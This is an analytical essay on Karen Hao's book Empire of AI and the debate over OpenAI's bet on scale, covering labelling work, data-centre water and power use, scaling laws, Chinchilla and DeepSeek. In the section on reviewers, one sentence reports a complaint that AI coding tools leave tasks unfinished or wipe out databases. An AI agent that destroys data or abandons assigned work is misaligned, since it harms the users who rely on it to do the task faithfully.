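# Karen Hao's Empire of AI and the dispute over OpenAI's bet on scale

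## OpenAI's turn to scale, 2017 to 2023, and whether it was a choice

*Empire of AI: Dreams and Nightmares in Sam Altman's OpenAI* is a book by the journalist Karen Hao about OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Penguin Press published it in May 2025. Hao had covered the company for MIT Technology Review before ChatGPT existed. For the book, she interviewed about 300 people, including more than 90 current and former OpenAI executives and employees (review in The Nation, 2025). She also drew on company memos and internal chat messages. OpenAI declined to cooperate, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, criticised the book in public. The book won the 2025 National Book Critics Circle Award for Nonfiction and the New York Public Library's 2026 Helen Bernstein award for journalism.

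Hao makes four claims:

1. OpenAI chose to advance AI by building ever larger models, and it could have chosen otherwise.
2. That choice rests on taking data, labour, energy and water from other people.
3. The benefits people want from AI do not require models of that size.
4. Small models built for one task, with the communities that will use them, are a workable alternative.

### Some basic concepts

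A neural network is a program made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each connection between two units has an adjustable number, called a parameter, that sets how strongly one affects the other. During training, an algorithm sets these numbers by repeatedly feeding examples through the network, measuring the error in the output, and adjusting every parameter slightly to reduce the error. The number of parameters is the usual measure of a model's size.

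Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this process requires. It depends on the speed of each chip, the number of chips and how long they run, according to a reader's notes on Hao's book (Wink, 2025). OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) calculates it for AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the present boom. AlexNet trained for five to six days on two graphics chips (GPUs). Each chip could perform at most 1.58 trillion operations a second, and OpenAI assumed that it ran at a third of that rate, which gives a total of about 500 quadrillion operations.

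Scaling means improving a model by increasing its size, its training data and its training compute. A scaling law is an empirical formula that predicts how the model's error falls as these quantities grow. It is usually a power law, in which each doubling of the data, for instance, removes the same percentage of the remaining error. Improvement therefore gets steadily more expensive, because each further step needs twice as much data as the one before.

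### How OpenAI committed itself

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory aimed at artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which it defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Hao calls its belief that scaling known techniques is the surest way to reach AGI the "scaling doctrine", and she traces it to particular people. She described three of them to Brodsky in *Cracking the 'Empire of AI'*. In her account, Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had helped build AlexNet as a graduate student, was an absolutist about neural networks who believed that a large enough one, with enough data, would develop humanlike intelligence. Altman, as an entrepreneur, saw scaling as the fastest path to dominance. Greg Brockman, the company's president, concentrated on the engineering.

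Those portraits rest on Hao's interviews. Early OpenAI correspondence provides a separate record of dates and figures. The company published it as *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (2024) in response to a lawsuit by Musk, a co-founder. OpenAI chose these emails to support its side of a dispute about its corporate structure, but the founders wrote them before the book or the lawsuit, and they wrote fairly candidly about scale.

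In February 2016 Sutskever wrote to Musk that nobody could build AI because the field lacked key ideas, that top people produce such ideas, and that massive clusters of machines "play a less important role". By June 2017 he had changed his mind and attributed 95% of progress to "the ability to run big experiments quickly". Previously, he argued, a laboratory with many chips could run many experiments at once but could not make any one of them much bigger, so a university group could keep up with Google. New methods now let hundreds of chips work together on one experiment a hundred times larger than a single machine could run in similar time. Sutskever estimated that the smallest cluster a laboratory needed to compete had grown by a factor of ten to a hundred.

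A month later he wrote that OpenAI should go from 600 GPUs to 5,000 as soon as possible, at a cost of up to $12 million for the hardware and another $5 million to $6 million to run it over the next year. Spending on hardware would have to rise exponentially after that, and he thought AGI might ultimately take less than $10 billion of hardware. In the same message he conceded that OpenAI was "still missing several key ideas", but he expected that enough hardware would lead to them, much as a big enough particle accelerator would let physicists work out the laws of nature. OpenAI's statement of March 2024, *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (2024), gives a simpler account, in which the company realised in early 2017 that AGI would require vast quantities of compute and billions of dollars per year.

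Sutskever planned to use self-play, in which programs improve by competing against each other, and the plan had little to do with language models. OpenAI's showpiece was a program that played the video game Dota 2. In January 2018, Brockman was still calling self-play a "credible path" in an email in which he also asked for a massive data centre. So OpenAI committed to compute before it knew which kind of model would make the best use of it. Sutskever's confidence also far exceeded the results so far. In July 2017, he wrote that within three years robotics should be completely solved, AI should prove a long-standing theorem, and AI systems should consistently win programming competitions. None of this happened within the three years.

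The trend outside the company seemed to support him. In May 2018 OpenAI calculated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, a 300,000-fold increase. Money was the obstacle. Musk, the biggest early donor, left the board in February 2018 and cut back his support. Fortune (2019) explained that OpenAI was also at a wider disadvantage because its corporate rivals often belonged to companies with huge cloud businesses and did not pay market rates for server time.

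OpenAI responded in March 2019 by creating a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit's control. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they invested, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI (2019) said in *OpenAI LP* that it had "decided to scale much faster than we'd planned" and would need to invest billions of dollars, largely in cloud computing. In July Microsoft invested $1 billion and became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, in a deal to build a platform that OpenAI (2019) said "will scale to AGI".

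By then OpenAI had a better use for the compute than Dota. In February 2019 it had presented GPT-2, a model trained only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. The model could nevertheless answer questions, summarise and translate at a rudimentary level, "all without task-specific training", according to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019). This was an early sign that a single general-purpose model, trained on broad data, might do many different jobs. GPT-2 was a transformer, a type of network introduced in 2017 that trains efficiently on many chips. The encyclopedia entry *GPT-2* calls it a direct scale-up of OpenAI's first GPT model, with about ten times the parameters and ten times the data.

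The full version of GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-3, in 2020, had 175 billion, over a hundred times as many. GPT-4 followed in March 2023, but OpenAI did not disclose its parameter count. Some of what is known about how GPT-4 was built comes from Hao, who told Brodsky that no one had trained a model across 10,000 chips before and that the engineers "had to figure it out in real time".

### Hao's case that it was a choice

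Hao starts from the view that no technology is inevitable. She takes it from *Power and Progress*, in which the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson draw that conclusion from a thousand years of history. On this view, a technology advances because enough people believe it is worth advancing. People with money and power are best placed to spread such a belief, so the resulting technology tends to follow their idea of what it is for and whom it should benefit. *Empires of AI by Karen Hao thoughts*, a pseudonymous blog post, quotes these passages at length but disputes them, as described below.

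Her main historical example is the contest between neural networks and symbolic AI. In symbolic AI, programmers write knowledge as facts and rules, and the program reasons from them. Neural networks are usually said to have won because they worked better. Hao agrees that this was part of the reason, and adds that they also suited the people funding the work. Symbolic systems were slow and costly to turn into products. IBM spent more than $4 billion trying to sell its question-answering system Watson to medicine, and in 2022 it sold the business for about a quarter of that. Neural networks brought quicker and more predictable returns. Companies could move them from one product to another without much specialist knowledge, and those with the most data had the advantage.

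Dessewffy, in *Too early to tell*, a long and mostly sympathetic review, reads the book as describing a series of contingent decisions that became constraints. At first the pursuit of AGI drove the scaling. Later, competition and investors' expectations drove it too, and what had begun as a choice came to look inevitable. A belief in scale could fulfil itself in this way, because a large model's success attracts money and imitators, the money buys larger clusters, and other lines of research fall behind for lack of people and funds. In STVP's *Corporate Structure for AI Companies* (2024), a Stanford talk, the speaker treats scale as a given, saying that large neural networks "need the compute, end of story" and justifying OpenAI's unusual structure by the cost of data centres.

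Hao has put the point more strongly in interviews. "There is no scientific basis for choosing that approach," she told Drilled, a climate news outlet. She said that before ChatGPT researchers had been heading "in the exact opposite direction", towards small models that learn from little data, and that Silicon Valley abandoned this work.

The dates give her some support. OpenAI published its evidence for scaling language models in January 2020. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reported that error falls as a power law with model size, data and training compute, in some cases across more than seven orders of magnitude. It also found that the best use of a fixed compute budget was to train a very large model on a relatively modest amount of data. These findings were a respectable scientific reason to build something like GPT-3, but they were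 published two and a half years after Sutskever's request for 5,000 GPUs, ten months after OpenAI set up the capped-profit company and six months after the Microsoft deal. Although OpenAI's researchers may well have seen early results before they published, the large institutional commitments came first.

### Two objections

The blogger's first complaint is that Hao is unfair to neural networks. The blogger argues that symbolic AI failed on its merits because people do not know how to write down most of what they know. We can recognise a face or a sarcastic remark without being able to state the rule. A symbolic system needs that rule and every background assumption, and it is of little use until most of them are in place. Early results, less need for scarce expertise and the ability to use existing data, which Hao presents as commercial advantages, would also appeal to a university or a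 public hospital. The blogger adds that a project that lost $4 billion with no end in sight does not look like one that would have flourished without commercial pressure.

This seems mostly right. When OpenAI announced the Microsoft deal, it listed an advance for each year from 2012 to 2019, from image recognition and translation to board games, speech synthesis and writing, and credited all of them to neural networks with growing compute. OpenAI was advertising its own method, but the advances were real, and symbolic AI had no comparable series of successes in those years. Hao's more careful wording still holds, since she says only that merit was not the whole explanation. But the example does little to support her main claim. One can accept that neural networks deserved to win and still ask why they had to become a hundred times larger every year or two. Hao's preferred alternative is a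 small neural network, and the history of Watson has no bearing on it.

*Empires of AI by Karen Hao thoughts* raises the other objection, that Hao conflates two meanings of "not inevitable". Technologies are contingent in the sense that they depend on people who believe in them, but it does not follow that anyone could have prevented them. If one laboratory drops an idea, another picks it up, unless somebody has enough control over a whole society's research to stop everyone at once. On this view, scaling would have happened anyway, and OpenAI's decision settled only who did it first.

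One fairly direct way to test this is to look for people who reached the same idea elsewhere. A group at the Chinese company Baidu reached it in December 2017. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) took leading models in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They cut each training set into slices, starting in some cases with a thousandth of the data and roughly doubling the size each time. For each slice, they searched for the model size that fitted it best, then recorded the error on examples the model had not seen. The work used about 50 years of GPU time.

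In all four fields the error fell as a power law, though more slowly than theory had predicted. For German-to-English translation the exponent was about −0.128, which means that doubling the data lowered the error by roughly 8%, and halving the error would take about 225 times as much data. Hestness and colleagues concluded that their results "underscore the importance of continued computational scaling". They published this more than two years before OpenAI's paper and more than a year before OpenAI created its capped-profit company. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019), which also came before OpenAI's paper, predicted error from model size and data size together and cited several earlier studies that had found power laws in training data.

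"No scientific basis" is wrong as a description of 2019, when OpenAI took Microsoft's money. It is closer to the truth for July 2017, when Sutskever was reasoning from Dota, the history of the field and Google's and Facebook's recent results with many chips. It is also defensible if it refers to scaling as a route to AGI. The Baidu group measured errors in translation and speech, and their curves don't show that a system that makes fewer such errors will eventually master every field of work.

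The two laboratories were connected. Hestness and colleagues cite an earlier study of Baidu's speech recogniser, Deep Speech 2, which had already shown power-law gains from more data. That study's first author, Dario Amodei, had since moved to OpenAI, where he co-wrote the 2020 paper. This weakens the case for a wholly independent discovery. But it arguably strengthens the objection, because researchers can take an idea to other companies, and one company giving it up would be unlikely to stop the rest from pursuing it.

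The Baidu results also bear on whether OpenAI might have pursued efficiency instead. The blogger, who rejects much of Hao's argument, wonders why the company did not make it its mission to reduce the compute that AI needs, given that the human brain runs on so little power. Hestness and colleagues found that better network designs lowered error at every data size but did not change how fast it fell as data grew. That favours scale in the long run. But error in translation fell so slowly with more data that, by the same arithmetic, a design that cut it by a tenth would match the gain from 2.3 times the data. Efficiency was a reasonable thing to pursue in 2017, and OpenAI could have pursued it alongside scale.

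Hao's description to Drilled of the field's direction before ChatGPT is incomplete. Many researchers did work on small models, and OpenAI itself wrote in 2018 that massive compute was "certainly not a requirement to produce important results". But the companies with the most hardware were already moving towards bigger models. Most of the largest training runs in OpenAI's analysis came from Google and its sister laboratory DeepMind. Sutskever estimated in 2017 that Google's main AI group had around 100,000 GPUs, when OpenAI had 600.

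It is less clear whether they would have got there as quickly without OpenAI. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, the largest training runs would have doubled in size about ten times between 2018 and 2021. The forum post *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* estimates that they doubled less than once. During those three years the Baidu paper was public and Google had far more chips than OpenAI, yet nobody trained anything much larger than the biggest systems of 2018. This weakens the argument that someone else would simply have stepped in. Another laboratory would probably have scaled up language models eventually, but on this evidence it could have been years later, and OpenAI's decision to go first strongly influenced how soon it happened.

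## The costs the book counts, and the water figure corrected in 2025

### What Hao means by an empire

Hao set out to write about AI and colonialism, and later chose OpenAI as the best way to tell that story. The Whiting Foundation's page *Karen Hao* reprints the passage in which she explains the comparison. She writes that European empires seized resources that were not theirs and exploited the people they subjugated. They justified this by claiming that they were superior and that they had to compete with other empires.

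Hao described four parallels between AI companies and empires to The Intercept (2026), a news outlet that is suing OpenAI over copyrighted material. The companies take people's work and personal data without permission or payment, including photos left in old Flickr albums. They pay very little to the workers who prepare that data. They employ or fund most AI researchers, so they influence what the public can learn about the technology. And each company presents itself as the good empire that has to beat an evil one. OpenAI once cast Google as the evil empire, and Silicon Valley now casts China in that role.

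Dessewffy finds the empire metaphor underdeveloped. The only explicit historical parallel he sees in the book is the British East India Company, a trading company that came to rule much of India, and he wonders whether Hao is describing familiar digital capitalism in more dramatic terms. His doubt about the word "empire" is reasonable, but readers can examine the costs without settling it.

Hao ties the costs to scale. She told Hendrix (2025), in *Decolonizing the Future*, that OpenAI decided to "blow up" its models, data and data centres to stay ahead, and that the rest of the industry followed. A larger model needs more text than anyone could select by hand, so companies scrape it from the internet. Much of that text is vile, so they need people to label examples for a filter. Training and running the model also takes more chips, which need buildings, electricity and cooling. Her main cases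 vary widely in how well they fit this account.

### The workers in Kenya and Colombia

GPT-3 had learned from hundreds of billions of scraped words and was prone to violent, sexist and racist remarks. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, an investigation for TIME (Perrigo, 2023), reported that a team of hundreds would have needed decades to go through that text by hand. OpenAI instead built a second AI system to detect such language, and needed labelled examples to train it. From November 2021 OpenAI sent tens of thousands of passages to Sama, a San Francisco company with staff in Nairobi. Some described child sexual abuse, murder or torture in graphic detail.

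About three dozen people read and labelled them. Perrigo examined payslips and contracts and found that the workers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI paid Sama $12.50. The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was then $1.52. Sama replied that workers could earn up to $3.74 after tax and that the $12.50 also covered premises, benefits and supervisors. All four workers Perrigo interviewed said the job had scarred them mentally, and that counselling was rare and unhelpful. Hao's book follows another worker, Mophat Okinyi, whose wife left with his stepdaughter as the work wore him down.

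Hao told Hendrix that there is only an "ideological subjective reason" to value this work at $2 an hour when researchers receive million-dollar packages. If she is right, the low pay had little to do with the size of the model. The contracts were worth about $200,000, enough for 16,000 hours at $12.50 an hour. Raising take-home pay from $2 to $4 for those hours would have cost about $32,000 before tax, and Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI two years earlier. It is harder to separate scale from the need to have someone read the passages, since that need arose from training on more text than people could check.

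In Colombia, Hao met Oskarina Fuentes Anaya, a Venezuelan who had trained for the oil industry before her country's economy collapsed. MIT Technology Review's *How the AI Industry Profits from Catastrophe* (2022), which Hao co-wrote, describes Fuentes's work on Appen, a platform that offers labelling tasks for a few cents each. In good times Fuentes averaged $70 a week. Later, she made only $6 to $8 in some weeks, less than the $10 minimum for a withdrawal, though a rare task might pay $300 in a few hours. After she missed a $100 task while out walking, she took walks only on weekends. She also left an alarm on overnight to wake her when work appeared.

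Large language models did not create this market. The same article traces the boom in labelling to carmakers such as Volkswagen and BMW, which were investing heavily in self-driving cars and wanted every frame of video marked up. By mid-2018 an estimated 200,000 Venezuelans had registered with two of the platforms. These self-driving systems need people to label their examples, whereas a language model like GPT-2 learns mostly from unlabelled text. Narrow models can therefore depend on cheap labelling too, and replacing large models with small ones would not by itself end the practice. Some of the work has since moved towards generative AI. *Venezuelan migrants relied on clickwork to survive. Now AI is replacing them* reports that Fuentes, by then 35, was still on Appen, with tasks that included judging whether an image was AI-generated and solving maths problems.

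Dessewffy's main objection concerns cases like hers. The AI industry, he argues, "does not 'break into' this world; it enters it." Poverty and hyperinflation came first, and the industry builds on, exploits and sometimes worsens them. He adds that data work gives people some agency along with the vulnerability. Fuentes said, "I've survived because of this platform." When Sama ended its OpenAI contracts eight months early, partly to spare its staff, workers objected that they had families to support. Most moved to lower-paid projects and some lost their jobs.

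The industry therefore did not cause Venezuela's crisis, and Hao's article calls the work a lifeline for people with no other options. But a company can treat people badly without having made them poor. The article also reports that Scale AI, another labelling company, recruited Venezuelans by promising better earnings, then cut their bonuses and closed the programme in April 2021. Scale said it pays fair wages everywhere. Dessewffy's point leaves open what these companies added to the existing hardship, which depends largely on what they paid, how much notice they gave and whether workers could appeal.

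### The water error

The book's main example of a community losing water to a data centre is Cerrillos, a municipality of about 88,000 people near Santiago, Chile. Google tried to build one there in 2019, nine years into a severe drought. Local activists found in Google's application that the centre could use 169 litres of drinking water a second. Hao wrote that this could be "more than one thousand times the amount of water consumed" by the whole population in a year.

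In an endnote, Hao calculated that the centre would use 5,329,584,000 litres a year at 169 litres a second. She divided that by 5,097,946 litres, her figure for what Cerrillos used in 2019, and got 1,045.

In November 2025, Andy Masley pointed out in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use* (Masley, 2025) that the divisor was impossible because it left each resident with about 0.2 litres a day, when an adult needs two to four litres just to drink. Masley, who runs an effective altruism group in Washington and does not claim to be a water expert, suspected that the figure was really in cubic metres, each of which is 1,000 litres. A local government document supported him, putting the whole water system's consumption in 2019 at 54,148,639 cubic metres. Cerrillos accounted for roughly a tenth of demand.

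Hao replied to Masley in the comments that the figure came from a freedom of information request to the municipal water agency. She said it had looked strange to her too, and a Chilean colleague had asked the agency whether the units were wrong. The agency never replied, but other journalists and organisations in Chile vouched for the number, and she kept it. By then she had also repeated the comparison in interviews, including the one with Hendrix.

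After Masley's post, Hao and her colleague investigated again and confirmed that the document had labelled cubic metres as litres. Hao (2025) published the correction on 17 December. In the corrected sentence, the centre "could use more water than the entire population of Cerrillos". She accepted that checking whether the document's numbers made sense would have prevented the mistake, and Masley praised her for the correction.

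They still disagree about the 169 litres. Masley notes that this was the most the centre could draw under its permit, and that Google's data centres in The Dalles, Oregon, had the same daily limit and used about a fifth of it. He therefore expects the centre to normally use around 1 million gallons a day, or 1.4 billion litres a year. (His post gives 1.77 billion, a conversion error.) He also prefers to compare the centre's use with the whole water system, which serves some 650,000 people.

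| Comparison | Data centre, litres a year | Compared with, litres a year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book as published | 5,329,584,000 | 5,097,946 (Cerrillos residents, wrong unit) | 1,045 |
| Hao's correction | 5,329,584,000 | 5,097,946,720 (Cerrillos residents) | 1.045 |
| Masley's expected use, against residents | about 1.4 billion | 5,097,946,720 (Cerrillos residents) | about 0.27 |
| Masley's expected use, against the whole system | about 1.4 billion | 54,148,639,000 (all customers) | about 0.026 |

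Hao kept the maximum because researchers do not agree on how much to discount it, and because companies can ask for more water later. Amazon asked to raise the limit at three data centres in Aragon, Spain, by 48%. The phrase "could use" is accurate for a permit, but a reader who sees only that figure will probably take it for normal use. Masley's estimate is a better guide to normal use, though it rests on one other site. His claim that Hao was wrong by a factor of 4,500 combines this disagreement with her unit error, and only the unit error, a factor of 1,000, is a plain mistake.

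The introduction to a podcast by Bateman and Masley (2026) exaggerates the mistake. It says the book overestimated "AI's water use by one thousand times", but the error affected one comparison for one building.

Hao's second correction was to a global estimate. She had written that AI could "consume" 1.1 trillion to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year by 2027. The study she cited, from the University of California, Riverside, gave that range for withdrawal, meaning all the water that data centres and the power plants supplying them take in. Most of that water returns to its source, and the study estimated that about 9% is consumed, meaning it evaporates. Hao changed "consume" to "use" and explained that the figure includes water for generating electricity.

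### What remains of the Chilean case

Even by the corrected figure, Google had asked during a long drought for permission to draw slightly more water than all the residents of Cerrillos used at home. Molly Taft calls this "nothing to sneeze at" in *You're Thinking About AI and Water All Wrong* (WIRED, 2025). The experts she interviewed thought that data centres' water use is not a national crisis in the United States but can be a serious problem in places already short of water. She also explains why the effect depends so much on the site. Evaporating water is a cheap way to cool chips, and a company that uses less water generally has to pay for more power to run electric cooling.

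Google never built the centre Hao described. The company received its first permit in early 2020. In February 2022, after local opposition, it applied to replace the water-cooled towers with air cooling, according to Climate Case Chart's *Municipality of Cerrillos (Google Data Center) v. Evaluation Commission*. The municipality and 13 residents then dropped their legal action, but one resident continued. In February 2024 a court partly reversed the permit and told Google to account for climate change, according to Reuters' *Chile partially pulls Google data center permit, seeks tougher environmental checks* (2024). That September Google withdrew the project and said it would start again with an air-cooled design, as Knobloch reported in *Potential environmental impact*.

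The case is therefore good evidence that a company was ready to draw heavily on a scarce water supply, and that residents and courts could stop it. It is weaker evidence about scaling, because Google applied to build the centre three years before ChatGPT, and PBS's *Google to pause plans for big data center in Chile over water worries* describes the centre as storing the data of millions of people.

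Hao reports that Microsoft's data centres in Iowa used about 11.5 million gallons of water in one month of GPT-4's training, during a drought. That was 6% of the local district's water. Masley calculates that it would water about 14 acres of Iowa corn. Both comparisons are fair, since the amount was a lot for one district to supply but very little compared with what the state's farms use.

### Electricity

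Electricity use rises more directly with scale than water use does. Hao cites estimates that the largest AI campuses may need 1,000 to 2,000 megawatts. Running constantly, one of them would use about 9 to 18 terawatt-hours a year. The world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (Enlit World, April 2026). One such campus would add 2% to 4% to that total.

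The International Energy Agency projects that data centres will use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030, with AI facilities accounting for about three quarters of the increase (*IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, Asianet Newsable, November 2026). Hao told The Intercept that Altman aims to build 250 gigawatts of data centres by 2033. She compared this with New York City, which draws 5.5 gigawatts on average. At full power, 250 gigawatts would use about 2,200 terawatt-hours a year, more than double the agency's projection for 2030. The agency expects slow grid connections and equipment shortages to hold back growth, so Altman's figure is better read as an ambition than a forecast.

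### Which costs come from scale itself

More efficient chips and software can slow the rise in electricity use as models grow, but so far they have not stopped it. The pollution depends more on where the power comes from. Hao cites Colossus, the supercomputer Elon Musk built in Memphis, which she says runs on 35 methane gas turbines in an area with a long history of dirty air. A regulator could require cleaner power or a different site without limiting the size of the model.

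Water use depends even more on where a data centre is built and how it is designed, as Google's switch to air cooling suggests, although air cooling uses more electricity. Disclosure would also help. Officials in Uruguay withheld the expected water use of another Google data centre as proprietary until a researcher sued, and an Oregon city fought a newspaper for months to keep Google's water use secret.

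Data is a harder case. If the law made companies pay publishers and artists for their work, large models would cost more, but companies could still build them. Getting permission from every person whose words or photos appear in a scrape of the internet is probably not feasible. Hao is therefore close to right that building models at this scale means taking personal data without permission, unless companies can filter it out or do without it.

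Scale also concentrates knowledge, at least while the largest models cost so much to train. Dessewffy observes that OpenAI soon needed more computing than universities and nonprofits could afford. Governments could fund public computing centres and require companies to let outsiders test their models. More people could then study large models, but very few organisations could still afford to build one.

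## The rebuttals of 2025 and 2026 about what scaled models can do

Whether scaling is worthwhile depends partly on what the largest models can do and whether smaller ones could have done the same. Reviewers of *Empire of AI* said fairly little about either question. Most of the technical case against Hao comes from people who were answering other critics of AI or who published before her book came out.

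### What the book's reviewers said

Dessewffy notes that Hao never assesses at length whether AGI is technically plausible. She treats it mainly as a story that helps companies gather resources and excuse present harm, so the believers in her book tend to look either naive or manipulative. He thinks she leaves little room for the possibility that some of them were optimistic because they had watched the systems improve.

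Technical writer Tom Johnson makes much the same complaint from experience in *Book review of 'Empire of AI'*, on I'd Rather Be Writing. After more than 20 years in the profession, he now steers AI to write documentation and edits the result. This makes it hard for him to see talk of AGI as just a means of manipulation, though he grants that Hao never explicitly dismisses AGI's potential. He also doubts that small, specialised models can win when more and more people want a general-purpose tool.

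Ftrain's *AI's Hot, Hot Mess*, a review on the writer Paul Ford's website, finds "one big thing missing from the book: The users." Hundreds of millions of people use these products. The reviewer also criticizes AI, complaining that coding tools leave tasks unfinished or wipe out databases. Heavy use is good evidence that people find ChatGPT useful, but weaker evidence about how large its model had to be, because users judge the answers without seeing the parameter count.

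Altman's criticism did not address scale. Before publication he wrote on X that OpenAI had cooperated on only two forthcoming books, by Keach Hagey and Ashlee Vance, and that some people were intent on twisting things. He did not name Hao. Hagey's *The Optimist* came out on the same day as *Empire of AI*, and The Economist's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman is a visionary with a trustworthiness problem* says Hagey's book could be called "the authorised version".

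Other readers were more interested in Altman than in his technology. *Sam Altman's track record of manipulation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, where many people take AGI very seriously, recommends the book while calling half of it a "hitpiece", then collects Hao's evidence about Altman's character. The book has therefore received little direct criticism on capabilities, and none of these reviewers tries to show that current models' abilities required scaling.

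### The argument over whether AI is a fake

The writer Dan Kagan-Kans made a broader attack in February 2026. In Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI*, he accuses left-wing intellectuals of treating language models as glorified autocomplete. His main targets are the linguist Emily Bender, her co-author Alex Hanna and the writer Cory Doctorow, and he never names Hao.

Bender holds that a system trained only on the form of language cannot, even in principle, learn its meaning. Kagan-Kans replies that no improvement in the models could count against this claim, so it cannot settle what they can do. He argues that predicting the next word well across trillions of cases probably forces a model to build some representation of the world. He compares dismissing this task as trivial to saying that carbon dioxide cannot warm the planet because it makes up only 0.04% of the atmosphere. He also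 quotes the magazine N+1, which predicted in autumn 2025 that progress "will stall", weeks before three much stronger models came out.

Catherine Bracy, of the advocacy group TechEquity, mostly agreed. In *The Critics are Right*, she argues that the left needs a political programme for AI whether or not AGI is close, because the technology is already changing society. She also points to a rebuttal by the journalist Brian Merchant, who argued that the left is leading on the issue. One reader of Transformer replied by insisting that the models have no conception of correct information and that no one has ever demonstrated their benefits. Another, a historian, wrote that academics in the humanities worry more about what the models do to education than about whether they work.

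Little of this applies to Hao. She writes near the end of the book that she does not mean to dismiss AI entirely, and her warning about corporate power would make little sense if the products did nothing. To answer her, proponents of scaling have to show that size produced abilities that better methods alone could not have produced.

### What the scaling laws predict

Their best evidence begins with the scaling laws. In these laws, "error" measures how little probability a model gave to the word that actually came next. (Strictly, models predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) Kaplan and colleagues found that when researchers choose the best model size for each budget, the error L falls with training compute C roughly as

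L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Ten times the compute multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a fall of 11%. Halving the error takes about a million times the compute. By most standards that is very little improvement for so much compute, but it is predictable. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says the company accurately predicted GPT-4's final error from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. Such predictability is valuable to a company about to spend a fortune on one training run.

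Kaplan and colleagues' advice to favour model size over data turned out to be wrong. By their formula, a developer with ten times the compute should train a model about 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and concluded that size and data should grow equally, each by about 3.2 times.

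DeepMind tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. DeepMind's earlier model, Gopher, used roughly the same compute but had 280 billion parameters and was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on a broad test of academic knowledge, compared with 60% for Gopher.

For about two years the industry built models several times larger than it needed to because of a mistaken formula, which partly vindicates Hao. But the correction required more than four times as much text, and scraped text is one of the things she objects to most, so a smaller model can be more extractive.

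A fall in error also doesn't show which abilities a model will gain. The error is an average over every token in a large body of text, and very few of those tokens depend on an ability such as addition. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann, Ryder and colleagues, 2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, reported that a version with 13 billion parameters could add two-digit numbers only about half the time, while the full-size model almost never failed, an improvement that couldn't have been predicted from the error curve.

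Some of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers, as Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). Suppose a model has to get all five digits of a sum right. If its accuracy on each digit rises steadily from 50% to 90%, its score for complete answers jumps from 3% to 59%. This makes the jumps less mysterious, but it doesn't help anyone predict whether a larger model will be able to do a particular job.

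### What DeepSeek showed

In January 2025, a few months before her book appeared, Hao argued in a thread on X that the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that relentless scaling was neither the only nor the best way to develop AI. DeepSeek had released R1, a model that rivalled OpenAI's best public systems at reasoning, and the reported training cost of V3, the model it was built on, was under $6 million.

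Tech Policy Press' *DeepSeek Prompts a Rethink*, which introduces an interview with Hao, quotes the computer scientist Vishal Misra, who welcomed a move "away from brute force approaches". It also reports doubts about DeepSeek's claims. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, said the company had far more of Nvidia's advanced chips than it could disclose.

The company's own figures allow a check that does not depend on the number of chips. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameter. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek-AI, 2024), the model has 671 billion parameters, divided into many blocks called experts. A small routing program sends each token to only a few experts, so about 37 billion parameters are used for each token. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, which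 works out to 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

| Model | Parameters active per token | Training tokens | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10^23 |
| Gopher (2021) | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 |
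| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |

DeepSeek's V3 used about ten times the compute of GPT-3 and nearly 50 times the data, and it has almost four times as many parameters in total. DeepSeek was working at a huge scale by the standards of 2020, when Hao says the industry had already taken the wrong path.

DeepSeek calculated its $5.576 million training cost for V3 by multiplying 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. As its report acknowledges, this leaves out earlier research and the experiments that led to the design. It also leaves out salaries, the purchase of the cluster of 2,048 chips, and the later training that turned V3 into R1. OpenAI said at the time that it had seen signs of DeepSeek training on the output of OpenAI's models. If so, some of V3's efficiency depended on OpenAI having already built a larger model.

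*The Empire of AI's Magnificent Delusions* (2025), a pseudonymous Medium post, calls Hao's argument the "DeepSeek fallacy", arguing that one efficient latecomer cannot discredit the approach that produced the original breakthroughs. It is easier to show a more efficient method after someone else has gone first. However, the post leaves out how well DeepSeek's V3 performed for the compute it used. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released five months before V3, used more than eleven times as much compute. V3 scored 88.5% to Llama's 88.6% on the knowledge test also used to evaluate Chinchilla, and 90.2% to Llama's 73.8% on a set of competition mathematics problems.

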